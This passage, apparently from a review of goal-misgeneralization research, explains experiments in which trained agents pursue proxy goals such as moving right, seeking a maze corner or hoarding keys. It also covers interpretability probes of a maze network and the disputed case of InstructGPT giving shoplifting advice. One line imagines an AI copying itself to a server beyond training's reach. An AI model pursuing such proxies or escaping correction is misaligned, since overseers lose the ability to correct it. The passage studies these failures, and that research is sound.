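If the critic assigns a high value to the end wall, that suggests the agent is trying to reach it. Ordinary test levels can't confirm this, because an agent that keeps moving right also ends up there.

Koch and colleagues separated aiming for the wall from moving right by making the wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through, while one that just moves right should keep going. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor then moved the agent away from that position.

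The agent did not stop at the wall in any of the 114 cases, so the chance that it would is probably below 3 per cent if the cases were independent. "Move right" therefore describes the actor's proxy better than "go to the wall", even though the critic's proxy was a place.

Training did not reward the actor for learning when to stop, because every successful episode ended at the coin. An actor that would have continued forever received the same reward as one that would have stopped at the wall. The critic was trained to predict when reward was near, and the end wall was a reliable sign of that. The actor and critic therefore learned different regularities, even though they trained on the same games and shared most of their image processing.

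A weakness of the experiment is that the agent's surroundings beyond the wall are unlike any in its training, so its behaviour there may not show much about how it behaves in normal levels. The first part of the result is more informative, because the agent still faced a familiar wall when it kept going.

Koch and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic learned to value the end wall instead, and the actor learned to move right rather than to seek the wall. The researchers warn that if an actor can depart from its critic in this way, an agent might pursue the wrong goal even when its critic has learned the true value of every situation. A developer who inspected only the critic would then miss the problem.

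### Does the agent register the coin?

An agent that runs past a coin in an unusual place may have detected the coin's position and ignored it, or its network may have discarded the coin as irrelevant detail. Trinh and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation while testing a remedy.

The researchers trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and another, the expert, on levels where the coin had been moved. They then ran the first agent on the moved-coin levels and had the expert choose the next action whenever the first agent was uncertain. They tried several measures of uncertainty, one of which counted the agent as uncertain when even its most likely action had a low probability. If the agent relied on the coin to choose its actions, moving the coin should have made it less certain.

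The agent rarely asked for help in time. It asked most often when it reached the right-hand wall, by which time it had usually passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have recognized that the expected coin was not there. A simpler possible explanation is that being pressed against the wall was unfamiliar, because training episodes ended as soon as the agent touched the coin. This could be true even if the agent had no notion of a coin. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better.

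The researchers then trained a separate program to choose at each step between the agent's action and the expert's. One version took the game screen as input, and it chose the expert's action 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another version took only the activity in the next-to-last layer of the agent's network, and it chose the expert's action 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent of the time without one. This version tended to choose the expert's action near ledges, where coins in these levels often lay, rather than in response to the coins themselves.

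The second program was learning from the reward in the moved-coin levels, so information about the coin would have helped it. Its failure to use that information suggests that the agent's network had discarded it before the next-to-last layer. The evidence is indirect, because an earlier layer might still contain the information, or the next-to-last layer might hold a faint trace that the program did not learn to use. The result is more consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that an invisible coin makes hardly any difference than with the original team's finding that a visible coin makes some.

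On this evidence, an agent that runs past a coin need not have considered the coin and rejected it, though it may look that way to a human viewer. PPO strengthened whatever image features helped to earn reward, and in the training levels the agent could reach the coin without ever locating it.

### Cheese in the corner of a maze

One could reasonably doubt that an agent following a rule as simple as "move right" has a goal in any interesting sense. This objection is weaker for the maze experiment.

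Procgen's Maze game puts a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese, which can be anywhere. Koch and colleagues adapted an idea of Hubinger's. They trained the agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the original game. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. Cheese in the Corner, the symbolic maze described earlier, is a later environment related to this one.

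The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. A mouse that only moved up and right would soon hit a dead end. To reach the corner of a maze it has never seen, the mouse often has to move left or down first. The agent therefore kept its ability to navigate but used it to reach the wrong place.

Because there is only one route from its starting point to the corner, such a mouse will get the cheese by accident whenever the cheese lies on that route. This is common in a small maze and rarer in a large one. As in CoinRun, an agent that ignores the reward can be expected to succeed sometimes. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that couldn't see the screen, they put the trivially achievable score for Maze at 4 out of 10.

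In both games, the agent could have learned to pursue either a visible object (the coin or the cheese) or a position, and it learned the position. Koch and colleagues suspected that the same preference explained both results. They suggested that training favours a rule such as "move as far right as possible" because it is simple in terms of actions.

This explanation fits CoinRun better than the maze. Holding down one button is simpler than looking for a coin. But reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze is almost as hard as reaching the cheese, because the mouse has to find a path through the walls either way. It only avoids having to locate the cheese first. If simplicity explains the maze result, it must be because a target that never moves is simpler to learn, not because the actions needed to reach it are simpler. In another maze, the team removed position as a cue and made the agent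 choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape.

### Keys and chests

The proxy in the last experiment is useful in its own right. Koch and colleagues built Barnett's proposed environment by adapting Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects coloured keys to open locks and steal a gem. In their version, any key opens any chest, and the other rules follow Barnett's proposal.

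The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The rules were the same in both. If an agent collects K keys in a maze with C chests, the number that it can open is limited by

chests opened ≤ min(K, C).

In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, the number of keys limits how many chests the agent can open, so each extra key lets it open one more. In a maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, the number of chests is the limit, and any keys beyond the third are worthless. The agent can open at most 3 chests in both mazes, as in the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

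At test time, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Its reward was much lower than in training. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

The game displays the keys that the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes tried to collect those for the rest of an episode, leaving chests unopened. An agent that understood what collecting a key means would have had no reason to do this. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to move towards anything that looks like a key. The display rarely contained many keys in training, because the agent soon used its few keys on nearby chests, but they piled up there in the test levels. Pursuing the displayed keys is close to a capability failure,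 since the agent is trying to do something impossible and accomplishes nothing.

### A useful proxy and a perfect one

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly during training, like redness and doors in the earlier thought experiment. Collecting keys is different because it is *instrumental*, meaning it is valuable only for what it makes possible. An unused key earns no reward, and training contained some evidence of this.

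In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, the proxy goal rewards both keys and chests. They describe most levels with few keys and many chests as only *approximately* non-distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy picks up keys earlier than it should, but it still opens the chests eventually and loses only a little reward from the delay.

With a discount of 0.999 per step, that loss is small. A 50-step detour lowers the present value of a chest by

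1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 per cent. Training did penalize unnecessary detours, but the signal was faint compared with the difference between opening a chest and not opening one. The keys experiment therefore shows something that CoinRun can't, which is that an agent can learn a proxy even when its training contains evidence against it, if following the proxy costs little enough.

Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have adopted the proxy, collecting keys, partly because it was less sparse than the intended goal of opening chests. Only chests give reward, but the critic's estimates can still encourage the agent to collect keys. An agent holding a key is closer to opening a chest, so a well-trained critic will raise its estimate of future reward when the agent picks one up. PPO then treats the pick-up as better than expected and makes it more likely.

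That encouragement was appropriate in training. It would cause no trouble later if the critic also learned that a key has value only while there is an unopened chest to use it on. But the critic had little opportunity to learn this, because the training levels had so many chests that there was almost always an unopened one for a spare key.

Even an agent that opens chests perfectly needs some keys, so the evidence for a wrong goal is the surplus keys the trained agent collects and the chests it opens late or never. The surplus could also mean that the agent values chests but has learned to do things in a bad order, gathering every key before it opens any chests. That explanation fits poorly with the episodes the agent spent chasing the keys in its own inventory, because it already had all the keys it needed, and an agent that valued chests would have gone to open the remaining ones.

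## Can the separation come from something other than moving or swapping an object?

In the coin, cheese and key experiments, the researchers separated the two goals by moving an object or changing the number of objects. The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues work the same way. But a system in use can encounter new conditions even if nobody rearranges its surroundings. In 2022, Shah and colleagues published four examples in which the separation comes from another source, and a fifth that they considered doubtful. They wanted each example to show the system behaving badly in the new situation, visibly keeping its skills, and performing some other task almost perfectly.

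| Example | Intended goal | Proxy goal | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster gridworld | Collect apples and avoid attacks by monsters | Collect apples and shields | Episodes last 200 steps instead of 25 |
| Tree gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | The agent becomes good at chopping |
| Expert-following agent | Visit spheres in the correct order | Imitate the other player | The other player visits spheres in a wrong order |
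| Gopher arithmetic | Work out an expression, asking only for unknown values | Ask at least one question, then answer | The expression has no unknowns |

### Longer episodes

The monster gridworld has 14 by 14 squares and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield. In that case, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

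Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then ran all of them for 200 steps. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200. During the first 25 steps, a monster is almost always nearby, so a shield is nearly always worth having. Later in an episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, which makes another shield useless, but the 25-step agents kept collecting them. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

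Nobody changed the rules or the reward, and the agents removed the monsters themselves. They could also see the whole grid at every step, including when no monsters were left.

Training even contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The 25-step agents ate some apples and earned a point each time, and they never earned a point for picking up a shield. An agent that always preferred shields would therefore have lost some reward in training, unlike the agent that pursued redness in the thought experiment about doors. The loss would have been small, because situations in which that preference is a mistake rarely arose within 25 steps. The keys experiment had already suggested that a proxy can survive if following it loses little reward, and the monster gridworld shows that the length of an episode can keep that loss small.

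The 25-step agents failed only partially. Their goal fell somewhere between preferring shields only when monsters are present and always preferring them. They still collected apples after the monsters were gone, but fewer than they could have. For each episode length, the researchers trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight, so the published results describe typical agents rather than the extremes.

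In the discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the paper, one of the researchers described from memory two problems the team had in getting this result. Early agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Other agents wandered without planning a route, possibly because the apples and shields were so close together that planning helped little. These problems correspond to the two conditions that Langosco and colleagues proposed. If the agent can outrun the monsters, shields have little connection with reward, and if it never needs to plan, it does not learn a skill that could later serve the wrong goal.

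### The agent's own success

The tree gridworld has no separate test. The agent acts and learns continuously on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, which starts with ten trees, and it earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. If *n* trees are left, the probability that a new one appears is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

With nine trees standing, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 0.29, or one new tree every three or four steps. With one tree it is about 0.09, or one every eleven or twelve steps. With no trees it is one in a million. The forest can therefore recover from heavy chopping as long as one tree is left, but it almost stops growing once none are left. The best long-run policy is to chop less when trees are scarce.

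At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the forest usually stayed full. Its reward rose as it learned to chop. But it kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and it soon destroyed the entire forest in most of the 256 copies of the world it was running in. It then got almost no reward for a long time. If all 256 forests had been bare, a new tree would have appeared in any of them only about once every 3,900 steps. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the forests recovered. By the end it mostly chopped when seven or more trees were standing. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, and the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

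To check that the agent's policy had changed, and not just the forest, the researchers saved copies of the agent at different points in training. They put each copy in a world with a fixed number of trees, where every chopped tree grew back at once, and scored it on a scale where 0 matched a random policy and 1 matched a policy that chops as greedily as possible. Around the time of the collapse, the agent scored clearly above 0 even with one to three trees. The final agent scored close to 0 with up to six trees and much higher with seven or more.

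An agent that never stops learning has no obvious training set, but we can pick any moment and treat the agent's experience before it as training and what comes after as the test. Until its reward first peaked, the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with two goals, chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. The agent then became skilled enough to cut down almost all the trees. It had never been in a nearly bare forest before, and there the two goals lead to different behaviour.

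Continual learning can correct a misgeneralized goal, but not always in time to prevent damage. In the tree gridworld, the correction came only after the damage, and was possible only because trees could grow back. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* extends the argument to a hypothetical AI system that copies itself to another server, where the training process can no longer change it.

It is least clear in this example, of the four, that the agent had a wrong goal. The agent had almost no experience of a scarce forest, so it may just have been unable to predict that chopping the last trees would end its supply, which is closer to ignorance than to a wrong goal. The researchers' definition requires that quick tuning would get the agent to chop sustainably, but this agent took a long time to learn to do so. That delay may be weak evidence about its abilities, however, because an agent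 in a bare forest has almost nothing to learn from.

The environment is simpler than the team had planned. They wanted to use monsters and shields here too, but could not find a learning algorithm that worked without episodes, and the agent typically did not even learn to collect shields. Removing the monsters and shields solved the problem. The published graphs show one run chosen at random, and runs with other seeds followed the same pattern.

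### A different companion

The agent that followed a misleading bot around the coloured spheres was trained to learn a task by watching another player, not to demonstrate a failure. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes the training. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) present the agent in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* as an example that they did not design. Edward Hughes, a member of Bhoopchand's team, alerted them to its behaviour.

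The agent earns 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere always earns a point, and the agent may go round the correct cycle in either direction. With five spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is

2 / (5 − 1)! = 2 / 24 = 1/12,

so copying a bot that knows the order is far better than guessing. Agents that trained without a bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The reward never paid for following, but training did include an extra exercise in predicting the bot's position, which encouraged the agent to attend to it. The bot also disappeared at random moments, so the agent had to remember the route.

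Both directions earn the same reward, so Bhoopchand and colleagues could test whether the agent copied its route from the bot. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed was in the direction the bot had shown.

When Shah and colleagues paired the agent with the misleading bot, it scored far worse than a random policy because it followed the bot so well. It entered one wrong sphere after another, while a random player seldom enters any. In an experiment by the agent's makers, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then left, and the agent continued on that route alone. "Stay close to the bot" is therefore too narrow a description of the proxy, because the agent was reproducing what the bot had shown it.

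The network's inputs included the penalties. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier and longer version of the makers' paper, reports a neuron in the agent's memory that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. A penalty weakened this response when the agent was alone, but not when the bot was present. This evidence comes from one neuron in a few episodes, but it suggests that the network could detect a penalty and that the bot's presence cancelled at least some of the penalty's effect.

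The researchers found the failure unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They proposed adding experts that make mistakes or have different objectives, so that the agent would learn when to copy and when to explore.

Their training method had also discouraged exploration. In a small, simple world, an agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to work out the order by experiment, without the bot. The researchers wanted to study imitation, so they kept adjusting the difficulty of the worlds to stop their main agent from reaching the last stage. This kept the agent dependent on a guide, though nobody had planned for it to follow a misleading one.

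This dependence makes it unclear how to classify the case. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to have the skill to discover the right order for itself, which the finished agent may have lacked, since it could not solve the task without a bot. The case easily fits Langosco and colleagues' looser definition. The agent could still have done better without discovering the order, since staying away from the spheres would have scored 0.

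### A different number of unknowns

The fourth example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues taught a task to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without further training. They used *few-shot learning*, putting worked examples into the text that the model is asked to continue. In each of the ten examples, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as −3 − f + q. The computer asks for the value of each unknown in turn and then gives the answer.

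The researchers then gave Gopher expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, they used 100 randomly generated sets of examples and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer. It handled one and three unknowns correctly. When there were none, it asked for a number already in the expression. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied with 6, it gave the answer 8.

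Gopher asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three, so it had not simply copied the two-question format. Its behaviour fits the rule "ask at least one question before answering", which agrees with the intended rule in all ten examples.

Before the ten examples, the text described a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and gives the result once it knows all the values. The model followed the pattern in the examples even though the text stated the intended behaviour in plain English. Similarly, the agents in the monster gridworld had information that counted against the proxy.

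The harm in this case is one unnecessary question. Gopher's competence was limited, and it made some arithmetic mistakes, such as giving −4 as the value of 6 + u when u was −4, but these mistakes do not explain the redundant questions. The researchers' definition allows this behaviour to be called pursuing a goal because it concerns only behaviour, though a sceptic could say that the model was continuing a familiar pattern of dialogue and that calling this a goal adds nothing. Gopher dates from 2021, and later language models may behave differently.

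The idea behind the experiment was that a system that has to gather information might learn to gather it for its own sake. According to recollections in the discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the experiment worked immediately, but many other ideas failed. In one, the team guessed that a model that had been summarizing news articles might learn to state facts about the world, and would invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. The model sometimes did this, but its behaviour seemed generally strange rather than competently aimed at a goal.

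The published examples are thus the successes from a larger number of attempts, apart from the expert-following agent and the doubtful fifth case, which the researchers found without such attempts. Shah and colleagues called for more systematic work, such as estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they change. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to this. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 new environments, and looks at whether an agent's behaviour can be predicted from its training.

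### The disputed InstructGPT case

InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store would be the most practically important of the five examples, because OpenAI had trained the model to be harmless as well as helpful. GPT-3 without this training responded to the same question with a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder, so training on human preferences had made the model answer. If this was goal misgeneralization, the proxy was to give an informative answer, and a harmful question separated it from the intended goal.

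The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI told its raters to prioritize helpfulness in training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, according to its paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Detailed advice on shoplifting could therefore have earned a high reward in training and then counted as a failure in the evaluation, even if the model made no error in generalizing.

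Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's developers about such answers. The developer guessed that the ratings had been noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. If so, the reward did not clearly favour either behaviour, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the example remained unclear.

*more examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal over the advice. If so, the advice was goal misgeneralization, and if not, the reward was at fault. But this test requires guessing how people would have judged an answer that the model may never have given them. It also does not establish the cause, because a rating that nobody gave cannot have influenced the model.

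The ratings people actually gave would be better evidence. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build values into language models, reports that InstructGPT's raters marked on a form whether each answer gave harmful advice, then ranked the answers from best to worst. With those records, OpenAI could check whether the raters tended to rank harmful answers above harmless ones. Outsiders have less information about later models. The survey found no mention of how OpenAI ranked its objectives for GPT-4 or in its follow-up work.

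## How can you tell that the agent is pursuing the proxy rather than failing at random?

Suppose a mouse that learned to find cheese in the top left corner scores close to zero after the cheese moves. A mouse that seeks the corner would get that score, but so would one that gets stuck in dead ends, follows walls, or heads for the nearest open space. The reward depends only on whether the mouse reaches the cheese, so it doesn't show whether the mouse is incompetent, pursuing the suspected proxy, or pursuing a different one.

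### Three requirements

Shah and colleagues wanted each of their examples to show *misgeneralization*, *robust capabilities* and an *attributable goal*. An attributable goal is some non-trivial task on which the system achieves a near-optimal score in the new situation. Their sphere-visiting agent showed all three when it followed the misleading bot, but only misgeneralization when its view was upside down.

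Success at a task is evidence of a goal only if the task is non-trivial, because any behaviour is perfect at some task. A mouse stuck against a wall, for example, succeeds perfectly at staying still. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) proposes measuring how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than chance does. In its simplest example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. In a larger gridworld, a perfect agent's score fell each time the target area was widened. More policies succeed when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence of a goal.

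A near-optimal score on one proxy doesn't rule out others. Langosco and colleagues accept that different goals might explain their agents' behaviour, but argue that showing that one plausible proxy exists is enough. That is reasonable if the aim is to prove that the failure can happen, since an agent that competently pursues any of these goals has the wrong one. It isn't enough to predict the agent's behaviour outside the test levels, because two proxies that agree in those levels may call for different behaviour elsewhere.

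### Could the agent have gone for the coin?

Shah and colleagues also require that people could tune the system to achieve the intended goal in the new situation quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the prompt for a language model, and it would mean some further training for a game-playing agent. A researcher could train the finished agent on levels where the goals conflict, count the steps it takes to reach a set score, and compare that count with a new network's.

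The coin-game agent is a hard case for this condition. Experiments by Trinh and colleagues suggest that its network discards the coin's position before the next-to-last layer, and Langosco and colleagues themselves say that such an agent might not recognize a coin in an unusual place. If the agent cannot recognize the coin, its failure to aim for it sounds like a missing capability.

But under the definition, an agent is capable if it can be retuned quickly, and this agent has a large head start because it can already jump gaps and avoid saws, which is most of what fetching a moved coin requires. It would probably learn to fetch one much sooner than a new network would, and so count as capable. Langosco and colleagues did not run this comparison. They trained new agents on levels where a few of the coins had been moved, which is evidence about what a network learns from the start, not about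 how easily a trained agent changes. The definition also sets no threshold for "quickly". Most people would call the agent capable if retraining took a tenth of the original steps, but they might disagree if it took half.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that a computer could apply, and they based it on a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to treat something as having goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Physics predicts the path of a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does. The moves of a network that plays the board game Go are far easier to predict from the goal of winning than from a long list of network settings. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room at this temperature" and "if it is cold, switch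 on the heating" are about equally simple.

The test compares two explanations of a recorded path, τ. In one, an *agent* has some goal R and usually takes a best action for it, with occasional lapses. In the other, a *device* follows a fixed table d, which gives an action for each kind of thing it may be facing, again with lapses. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the possible goals or tables:

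p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Here the prior is the weight that each goal or table receives before anyone sees the path. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

Averaging over the tables keeps the device explanation from being favored too easily. The original gridworld had about 10¹⁴ possible tables without lapses, so one would fit almost any short path. But each table has a tiny weight, so one that fits by luck adds little to the total.

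Orseau and colleagues tried the test on several paths. It classified running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of a device, although an observer might be tempted to say that the wall-follower wants to avoid the walls. It classified a wandering route as an agent's, even though the route took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach.

Langosco and colleagues define a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its test paths. The same calculation can rank the candidate goals, since the probability of a goal R given a path τ is proportional to p(τ | R) × prior(R).

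They checked the definition in a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals were all the squares that the agent could reach, plus the goal's actual position in each episode. They report negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Path | Agent: −ln p_agent | Device: −ln p_device | Reported P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
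| Straight to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

To turn the two numbers into a probability, call them A for the agent and D for the device. Bayes' rule then becomes

P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D)).

For the path to the old position, A − D is −15.9. Since e^(−15.9) is about one ten-millionth, the path is almost certainly goal-directed. For the random steps, A − D is 3 and e³ is about 20, so the probability that they are goal-directed is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The reported figure is nearly 7 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of 2.6. Rounding A and D to 72 and 69 could explain the discrepancy.

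In the random case, the device explanation fits only slightly better than the agent explanation. Fifty steps chosen at random from four directions have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69, so the tables did about as well as guessing. Orseau and colleagues' random path was 100 steps long, so guessing would score 139. The device scored 141.6 and the agent 144.1, both slightly worse than guessing. A low probability of agency therefore does not mean that a simple rule explains the behaviour.

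The gridworld is also an easy case for the test, because a script generated all the paths. Langosco and colleagues wrote one rule that always went straight to the old position and another that moved at random, and the test distinguished them. Trained networks behave less regularly, and it isn't obvious how the test would classify the coin-game agent. "Move right, and jump if something is in the way" resembles the wall-following rule, which the test classified as a device. But a table that timed every jump around saws and enemies would have to be very long, which favours explaining the behaviour by a goal. If the test classified the agent as a device, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would not meet the formal definition published with it.

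Comparing an agent model with a device model can also mislead when the agent has more than one goal. Orseau and colleagues recorded a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A model of an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 on this path, worse than the device model's 64.5 (lower is better). When they allowed the agent to change goals, its score fell to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues did not allow such changes in their version.

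The main obstacle is computation. The test needs the best action for every candidate goal in every situation on the path, which is easy to compute when the goals are squares on a small grid. For a game played from images, a researcher would first have to list and weight the possible goals, and might then have to train a separate agent for each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. MacDermott and colleagues expect similar difficulty with their measure, which they tested in a gridworld of 4 by 10 squares. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a substitute meant to need less computation. They trained a classifier to distinguish policies optimized for a random reward from policies chosen at random. Their results are preliminary, and the classifier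 estimates only whether a policy looks goal-directed, so it would not identify the corner as the mouse's goal.

### Checks that a small study can afford

A cheaper approach is to score the finished agent on the proxy reward that the designer wrote to sort the levels, which costs only some extra test runs. Together with the intended reward on both kinds of level, this score gives a pattern that narrows down the explanations:

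| What the agent has learned | Intended reward where the goals agree | Intended reward where they conflict | Proxy reward where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | High | High | Low |
| The suspected proxy | High | Low | High |
| A different proxy | High | Low | Low |
| Skills that break down when the cheese moves | High | Low | Low |
| A few memorized routes | Low | Low | Low |

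Abdel Sadek and colleagues used these checks to support their claim that standard training had produced proxy-seeking mice. In both cheese mazes, all their agents scored well on new levels where the goals agreed. On levels where the goals conflicted, proxy reward was high in the settings where intended reward was low, as expected if the agents were pursuing the suspected proxy.

Keys and Chests was less clear-cut because its proxy is hard to write as a single reward. The researchers instead measured the average number of keys the mouse carried, where anything above three was surplus. This is weaker evidence than reaching a corner, since a mouse bad at finding chests would also accumulate keys. In one case in this maze, the checks did detect a lack of skill. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did poorly when keys were scarce, a situation they had never encountered.

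A proxy score means little unless it is compared with chance. In their small 5 by 5 mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out. The random agent took 96 steps on average, while a trained agent took 4. Speed is a better sign of competence here than the discounted score, because with a discount of 0.999 per step, an agent that arrives after 96 steps still earns about 0.91 of the full reward.

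Averages can also hide a mixture of behaviours. A mouse that gets half the available reward may be finding the cheese in half of its possible positions, or finding it half the time in every position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated this by fixing a maze's walls and the mouse's starting square, then placing the cheese in 122 different positions in turn. Some agents had blind spots, positions where they did badly although they succeeded elsewhere. Neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes such an agent fully. The researchers mapped only one agent per training setting, so the location of a blind spot may be due to the random seed.

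If the proxy score is also low, or if two proxies would both earn a high score, the researcher needs levels in which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. The CoinRun experiments used the invisible coin and the permeable wall for this purpose. It also helps to check whether an agent's choices are consistent, because an agent failing at random would show no consistent preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, one score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of new pairs.

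### Inside the maze agent

Behavioural checks cover only the situations that someone thought to test. MacDermott and colleagues note that a goal may predict behaviour well in one set of situations because it correlates with the agent's real goal there, and suggest that evidence from inside the network could help. The fullest attempt to find such evidence in an agent that misgeneralizes its goal is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

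Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese placed within a different-sized region at the top right of the maze. The region was only the corner square for the first network, 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5 by 5 region. They tested it in mazes with the cheese outside that region, and kept only those where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point, which they called the *decision square*. This removes mazes where the agent would run into the cheese on its way to the corner.

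The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 runs. In other mazes it passed the turning and went towards the corner, and in a few it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The networks trained with the two smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares.

The choice was partly predictable. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted 82.4 per cent of the runs correctly, whereas always guessing "cheese" would be correct for 71.4 per cent. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese if it lay far from the corner or far from the decision square. Both the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square seemed to matter. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because that distance is irrelevant to an agent whose only goal is to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues took it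 as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point and had little or no effect in several of the other networks.

The researchers then looked inside the network for information about the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that forms a rough map of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed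 in only 11 per cent.

A stricter version of the experiment gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place, so the channels seem to carry other information too. But this average includes many squares where the position of the cheese doesn't affect the best move, and it may therefore understate the effect where the agent has to choose.

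The researchers could also steer the agent. When they raised one number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching place in the maze. This worked best for places near the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. In another experiment, they recorded the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese, then subtracted it as the agent moved. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they examined it behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more.

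This network meets Shah and colleagues' capability condition much more clearly than the coin-game agent does. It represents where the cheese is and often goes there without retuning, so when it heads for the corner instead, that is probably not because it can't recognize or reach cheese.

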